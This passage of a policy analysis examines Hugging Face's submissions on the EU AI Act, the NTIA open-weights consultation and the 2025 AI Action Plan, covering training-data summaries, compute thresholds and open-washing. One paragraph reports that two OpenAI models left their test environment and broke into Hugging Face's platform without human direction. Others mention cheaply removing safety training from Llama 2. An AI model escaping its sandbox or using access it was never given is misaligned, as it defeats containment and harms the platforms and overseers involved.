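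Most people who adapt someone else's model do not have these duties. Anyone who adapts a model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then needs to document only the changes.

Apps built on a model come under separate rules. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems that are high-risk or prohibited, or that must tell users they are dealing with AI. The law firm Orrick called the open-source exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). A chatbot on Hugging Face's Spaces may therefore be subject to legal requirements even if almost none apply to the model behind it.

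### The training-data summary

The Act required a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content and left the AI Office to decide what that meant. In June 2024 Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), of Open Future and Mozilla, published a blueprint for the summary template and thanked Jernite, among others, for help. They wanted the summary to let people exercise their copyright, privacy and other rights without forcing developers to reveal trade secrets.

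Jernite defended the blueprint in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, particularly its proposal that developers list the main websites they had copied. He used FineWeb, a dataset with text from 4 million web domains, to show how much such a list could reveal.

| Domains listed | Share of all domains | Share of FineWeb's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.0025% | 5% |
| Top 1,000 | 0.025% | 13% |
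| Top 10,000 | 0.25% | 28% |

A short list would take little work to produce and give rights holders somewhere to start. But it would leave out most of the data, and a novelist or small news site would rarely be in the top 10,000.

In January 2025 the AI Office presented an outline of its template. Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025) welcomed several ideas from the blueprint but found that the outline was still inadequate for people trying to exercise their rights. The European Commission published the final version that July as its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. It requires large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, which would be 400,000 domains for FineWeb. Small and medium-sized firms need to list at most 1,000.

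The template adopted the kind of list Jernite had recommended. But he was one of many people asking for more disclosure, and the European Commission had received over 430 responses to its consultation on general-purpose models, according to its *General FAQ*.

### The Code of Practice

The Act also called for a voluntary Code of Practice that developers could follow to show compliance. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025, and Hugging Face commented on each of the three drafts.

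Hugging Face mostly asked for more documentation. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its response to the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, it objected that developers would no longer have to tell the companies building on their models what was in the training data. It also wanted energy use and certain evaluations to be made public rather than disclosed only to authorities. It welcomed the draft's relief for open-source models, although the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already left those models out of its transparency section. The drafters had little choice, because the Act itself exempted them.

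Hugging Face also complained that writing a copyright policy was a disproportionate burden for open developers, whose models people use in many countries and for many purposes. The Code could make the policy easier to write but could not waive it, because Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires one from every provider of a general-purpose model.

Hugging Face objected most strongly to the list of systemic risks. Under the third draft, developers of the largest models would have had to assess cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Hugging Face accepted only cyberattacks as concrete enough to measure. It argued that without a scientific consensus on how to test for the other risks, a big company could produce impressive-looking paperwork while a small open project could not prove that it had been careful. In Hugging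 Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), Jernite had proposed focusing on harms from careless deployment, such as AI-written code causing an outage on the scale of the CrowdStrike failure.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) raised similar concerns about small open-source projects and complained that the first draft dealt with bias last and too narrowly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, wrote in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* that the first draft would have made it impossible for open-source projects to comply.

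The drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to develop models with systemic risk, so this burden fell on few open projects at first. Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best. The final Code kept all four risks.

In March 2025 Hugging Face described loss of control, as the draft defined it, as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, by 高 (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's own platform without human direction. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The incident makes leaving loss of control off the compulsory list much harder to defend, but it doesn't answer the point about small developers,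 who still need tests they can afford.

### Guides for developers

Hugging Face also published guides explaining the law to its users. Jernite wrote the December 2024 guide with his colleagues Bruna Trevelin and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee. A longer one followed in August 2025, co-authored with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, according to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025). The longer guide came with an interactive tool that uses developers' answers about their project to identify which articles apply.

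The guides are useful and fairly cautious about unsettled questions. They are also good for Hugging Face's business, since the 2024 guide recommends the company's model cards, watermarking features and opt-out tools as ways to prepare for compliance.

### The law in late 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The regulation reworded Article 25(4) but kept that article's open-source exception, and it left Articles 2(12) and 51 to 55 unchanged.

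They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers both systems intended for the purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An open-source licence is no defence, because Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems, though authorities should consider how a developer released a system when they judge what corrections are reasonable. The ban seems to fit the undressing apps that AI Forensics found on Spaces. The provider there would usually be whoever uploaded the app, so Hugging Face's own liability is less clear.

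Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers and that some concerned copyright and missing training-data summaries. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

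### The charge of open-washing

Developers can qualify for the exemption without publishing any training data. Critics argue that the exemption encourages open-washing, in which a company publishes a model's weights and calls the model open while hiding its training data. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems in 2024 and concluded that many supposedly open ones were "open weight" at best. inno3's *Open Source and AI* also criticises the Act for interpreting open source narrowly.

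The Act's drafters recognised in Recital 104, which DATUREX reproduces, that a free licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or copyright compliance, so open models must still have a copyright policy and a data summary. But the exemption also removes the requirement for technical documentation, which covers where the data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it. Closed developers must keep this documentation ready for the AI Office, while open-weight developers need not, even when they too keep their training data secret.

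The coalition never proposed making data disclosure a condition of the open-source exemption, and Hugging Face hosts many models that would fail such a condition. But in its paper the coalition defined meaningful transparency as including the provenance, composition and processing of training data, and it wanted documentation and data governance for every foundation model on the market. One of the paper's best examples was the portrait app Lensa, which produced sexualised pictures of women. Because the dataset behind the app's image model was open, a journalist could search it and find pictures that encouraged this.

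Early results suggest that secrecy about data is not mainly an open-weight problem. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found 80 published summaries and had graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
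| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, was graded lower on its training-content summary than OpenAI was for its closed model, while Pleias and Hugging Face showed that small open developers can write good summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method. Gahntz also worked on the 2024 blueprint, so the grades may partly reflect what its supporters wanted a summary to contain. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thought needed one. Most of these models came from large companies, and they included both closed models and GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI had published.

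## The submissions to NTIA in 2024 and the White House in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined dual-use foundation models as those that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. It let the Commerce Department change the order's reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and told the department to advise the president on open weights after a public consultation.

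NTIA published its consultation questions in February 2024 and received 332 comments, according to its resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Hugging Face submitted a 20-page response.

### The case against singling out weights

Hugging Face argued that weights are only one part of openness, which also covers the training data and how a developer trains and deploys the model. NTIA had asked whether weights become "widely available" at some number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. The company replied that who has access matters more than how many people do, and that developers can use gating to share weights with a few independent researchers who are well placed to find faults.

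Hugging Face argued that most risks of open-weight models resemble those of other software and also apply to closed models. Users can bypass closed models' safeguards, and a free, heavily advertised service may do more harm because more people use it. The company also thought hostile governments would rather build their own models than download open ones.

So when are open weights worse? Hugging Face gave three conditions for any model, open or closed, to make an attack more dangerous: it makes a new kind of attack possible, it lowers the overall cost, and the attacker could not have built a tailored model instead. For open weights to be riskier than a hosted model, three more had to hold:

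- The attacker needs to retrain the model in a way the hosted service does not allow.
- Software can easily recognise the malicious output as malicious.
- The hosted service's safeguards withstand basic attempts to evade them.

The last two conditions describe when a closed provider can stop misuse. For example, malware code can look like legitimate code, so a provider may not know what to block, in which case keeping the weights secret does not prevent the misuse.

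This approach is useful, but it underrates what a closed provider can see, because a provider can watch accounts as well as individual outputs. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The episode is also evidence against the company's view of hostile governments, since these hackers chose to use someone else's model.

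### Intimate images

NTIA asked which risks were the most severe and the most likely. Hugging Face chose intimate images made without the subject's consent, partly because openness affects that risk. This was a concession from a company that hosts image generators. Hugging Face proposed more access to training data, as Jernite had argued, and models designed to be harder to misuse. It wanted governments to target particular uses and to give guidance for all models, open or closed.

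NTIA was firmer, finding that open models had increased the risk of both non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material beyond what closed models and older tools allowed. Open models cost little to use and can produce unlimited amounts of this material, whereas the provider of a closed model can restrict prompts. However, a closed model had produced the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

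Many of the models involved are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million parameters, far below the order's threshold of tens of billions. The clearest harm in the consultation therefore came from models outside the order's definition, as Hugging Face had pointed out. Hugging Face's remedies are weaker than its account of the problem, though. Open training data helps researchers find out why a model can produce these images, but it doesn't stop people who already have the model from making them.

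### The compute threshold and voluntary reporting

Hugging Face opposed relying on 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any other single number, to identify risky models. Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and the relationship changes as methods improve. Developers also have a reason to stay just below any threshold that brings extra duties. NTIA showed that parameter counts are an imperfect guide too. Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only Llama 2 70B met the order's size requirement.

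These are good reasons not to make compute the only test. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The company did not discuss this advantage. NTIA settled on using such numbers as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Hugging Face wanted any threshold to initially trigger voluntary reporting. Developers would disclose which repeatable evaluations they had run, rather than their red-teaming results. Outsiders could then rerun the tests, and regulators would learn how to interpret them. The weakness is that developers with alarming results have the most reason not to take part, and those that do take part could list their tests without giving the scores.

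The company supported mandatory transparency for all commercial products, which was more than Delangue had asked of Congress. It also wanted extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that need a lot of cloud computing because of their size or number of users. That criterion would cover the most popular closed services but not a small open-weight model that people ran at home.

### Recalling a model

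NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release. Hugging Face answered that platforms could add warnings, restrict access, steer users to safer models or remove a model, as it did when it limited GPT-4chan. It admitted that for models shared by torrent, updates and removals often depend on reaching users in other ways and on measures taken wherever they run the model. NTIA cited the company's comment when it explained that weights can keep circulating after a platform removes them.

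### The security objection

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, emphasized this problem more. His *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) made Matheny's point that nobody can take back published weights, and added that users can undo safety training cheaply. NTIA's report cites researchers who did so with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

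Withers also disagreed with Hugging Face about governments, arguing that a state may have data that no AI company has, such as records of how its hackers developed their attacks, and could use it to turn a general model into a better hacking tool. Withers added that publishing weights would undercut US export controls on advanced chips, because a Chinese laboratory could download a model that it lacked the chips to train.

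He also questioned the comparison with open-source software. When more people read a program's code, they can find and fix more bugs. But part of the danger of an AI model is that it works as intended for someone who wants to do harm, and having more people examine the model does not fix that. People also cannot read a neural network's weights as they would read code.

Withers accepted that published weights help researchers, let companies adapt models and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and he did not propose a ban. He suggested that while the United States was ahead, it could encourage the spread of models about as good as China's or slightly better, and discourage the release of its most advanced ones. This is more precise than what either side usually proposes, but it depends on an American lead, because withholding American weights denies Chinese companies much less once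 they publish strong models themselves.

### What NTIA decided

NTIA built its report around marginal risk, the harm that publishing weights adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. If a search engine already provides dangerous instructions, a model that repeats them adds no marginal risk. NTIA also asked whether a future model would add anything to the weights already in circulation.

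In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a threshold was crossed. The government would also monitor the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it, because that is how long it has to respond. NTIA admitted that waiting for evidence had a flaw, since proof that a model is dangerous might arrive only after its release.

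NTIA left the publication of model weights unrestricted, the outcome Hugging Face most wanted. But NTIA also wanted the government to be able to compel audits where appropriate and to set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released. It listed, as a possible future measure, requiring platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, which would directly affect Hugging Face.

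The report cites the company's comment in eight endnotes and Solaiman's paper on release in three, one of which cites both. These notes support points about research, competition, bias and the ways weights spread, but not the recommendation to monitor rather than restrict. NTIA cited more than a dozen other commenters, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, for the marginal-risk approach. Its staff clearly read Hugging Face's submission, but many organisations were asking for the same result.

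### The White House submission

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. His administration then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Avijit Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman replied for the company that March, organising its requests under three pillars (Hugging Face, 2025).

The first was support for open models and open science. The company asked the government to expand NAIRR beyond its pilot, reserve some publicly funded computing for open-source projects, and invest in open datasets. It warned that publishers were selling data to developers of closed models for hundreds of millions of dollars, which could shut out smaller developers. It also proposed tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public data.

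The second pillar was efficient and reliable adoption. It included research on small models, federal standards for measuring energy use, and training to help agencies test the AI systems they buy. The third was security and standards, where the company wanted evaluations with open data and tools, and documentation for AI systems used in security-sensitive work.

Much of this had already been in the 2024 comment, including documentation, a larger role for NIST, NAIRR and better evaluation, but the presentation had changed a good deal. Hugging Face had described itself in 2024 as based in the United States and France, and in 2025 it called itself a "community-driven U.S. company". American leadership became a main argument for openness, and efficiency got its own pillar. The 2025 submission omitted intimate imagery, which the company had called the most serious and pressing risk a year earlier.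 Where Hugging Face had previously called for transparency requirements on all commercial products, it now asked only for documentation standards for security-sensitive uses.

The submissions differ partly because NTIA had asked about risks, while the White House wanted ideas for keeping America ahead. Still, the 2025 submission's section on security and standards could have included a sentence on intimate images, since the problem remained. Hugging Face seems to have chosen the arguments that the new administration was most likely to accept.

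### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan described open models as valuable to startups, to researchers and to organisations with data too sensitive to send to a closed provider. It also described them as geostrategically valuable because they could become global standards. The plan called the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

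| Hugging Face's request, March 2025 | The Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Expand NAIRR beyond its pilot | Build a "lean and sustainable" operation for NAIRR and bring in more resources from technology companies |
| Reserve public computing for open-source projects | Improve the financial market for computing so that startups and academics can buy it more easily |
| Invest in open datasets, with tax incentives for contributors | Build scientific datasets, without the tax incentives |
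| Expand NIST's role and build on its risk framework | Give NIST more evaluation work, but remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework |
| Set federal standards for measuring AI's energy efficiency | No equivalent |
| Help agencies evaluate the systems they use | Publish guidelines for agencies' own evaluations and invest in places to test AI |

The plan also directed NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Hugging Face and the administration agreed on the central question of whether to restrict open weights. The plan offered less public spending than the company wanted, and the change to NIST's framework removed some of the social concerns that the company had raised in 2024.

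More than 10,000 people and organisations sent comments, and DeepSeek's success that January had already given Washington a reason to want strong American open models. The overlap in the table is therefore weak evidence of whose comments mattered.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, neither a written reply to a public federal notice nor testimony to a congressional committee counts as a lobbying contact. A company can therefore do everything described so far in Washington without registering. Lobbying disclosures would mainly add information about private meetings and paid lobbyists.

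### The 2,000-fold return

Hugging Face told the White House that open systems have a "2000x multiplier effect", so $4 billion invested could generate $8 trillion in value. A year earlier, it had used the same underlying figures to tell NTIA that investment in open technology pays off more than 1,000 times over.

The numbers come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They estimated that it would cost about $4 billion to write the world's widely used open-source software once (the production cost), and $8.8 trillion if every company that used a piece of this software had to write its own version (the replacement cost).

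Suppose a programming tool costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it. By this method its replacement value is $200 million, or 2,000 times its production cost, but that ratio is just the number of users. If the government paid $100,000 for a second tool and nobody adopted it, the return would be zero.

The replacement value also differs from what companies would lose if the free tool disappeared, because they would not all rewrite it. Some would buy a commercial version, others would share the cost and a few would do without. The paper measures how much companies rely on software that has already succeeded, so it cannot predict the return on the next $4 billion. Its findings are even harder to apply to AI models, which cost far more to run than most software and go out of date faster.

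The same paragraph of the submission gives a smaller figure for open source's contribution to European GDP in 2018, €65 billion to €95 billion. The European Commission, which published the study behind that figure, estimated that EU companies invested around €1 billion in open source that year. Even taken at face value, these figures give a ratio of between 65 to 1 and 95 to 1, far below 2,000 to 1.

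### OLMo 2, OlympicCoder and the gap with closed models

To show that open models had caught up, Hugging Face wrote in its submission that OLMo 2, a model with published training data and methods, matched OpenAI's o1-mini. But the Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2, announced in March 2025 that the 32-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. Hugging Face probably confused GPT-4o mini, a cheap general-purpose model, with o1-mini, a reasoning model that was much stronger at mathematics.

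The other example was OlympicCoder, Hugging Face's own model. Hugging Face claimed in one part of the submission that it beat Anthropic's latest Claude model on "complex math questions", and in another that it surpassed Claude 3.7 in "coding performance". The company's release of the model supports only a narrower version of the second claim, because the comparison used problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so a high score does not show that a model is better at the work programmers do, such as changing a large existing program.

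OlympicCoder is also an awkward example of American leadership, because Hugging Face built it by retraining a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1. This demonstrates well what open weights make possible, but the submission did not mention how the model was built.

In 2024, commenters told NTIA that open models were six to 18 months behind closed ones. Withers thought rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Open developers have therefore stayed closer than he feared, but they have not caught up as Hugging Face suggested.

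### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Hugging Face and more than 200 other companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also signed, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories argued that open weights spread AI through the economy, keep prices down and let customers control their own data. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and for no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and wanted targeted legal measures against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

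Microsoft and the other signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and others can modify it in ways that are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". NTIA had identified the difficulty with this two years earlier. By the time a harm is demonstrated, the weights may already be public, and the signatories themselves accepted that modifications are hard to reverse.

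The alliance was far larger than the group of six organisations that wrote to the EU in 2023, but it asked developers for less. The letter contains no request for model documentation or disclosure of training data, both of which Hugging Face had told NTIA were part of openness. Many of the signatories keep their training data secret, so a demand for disclosure would have been hard to agree on.

The Action Plan had already left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and the signatories were trying to protect that freedom.
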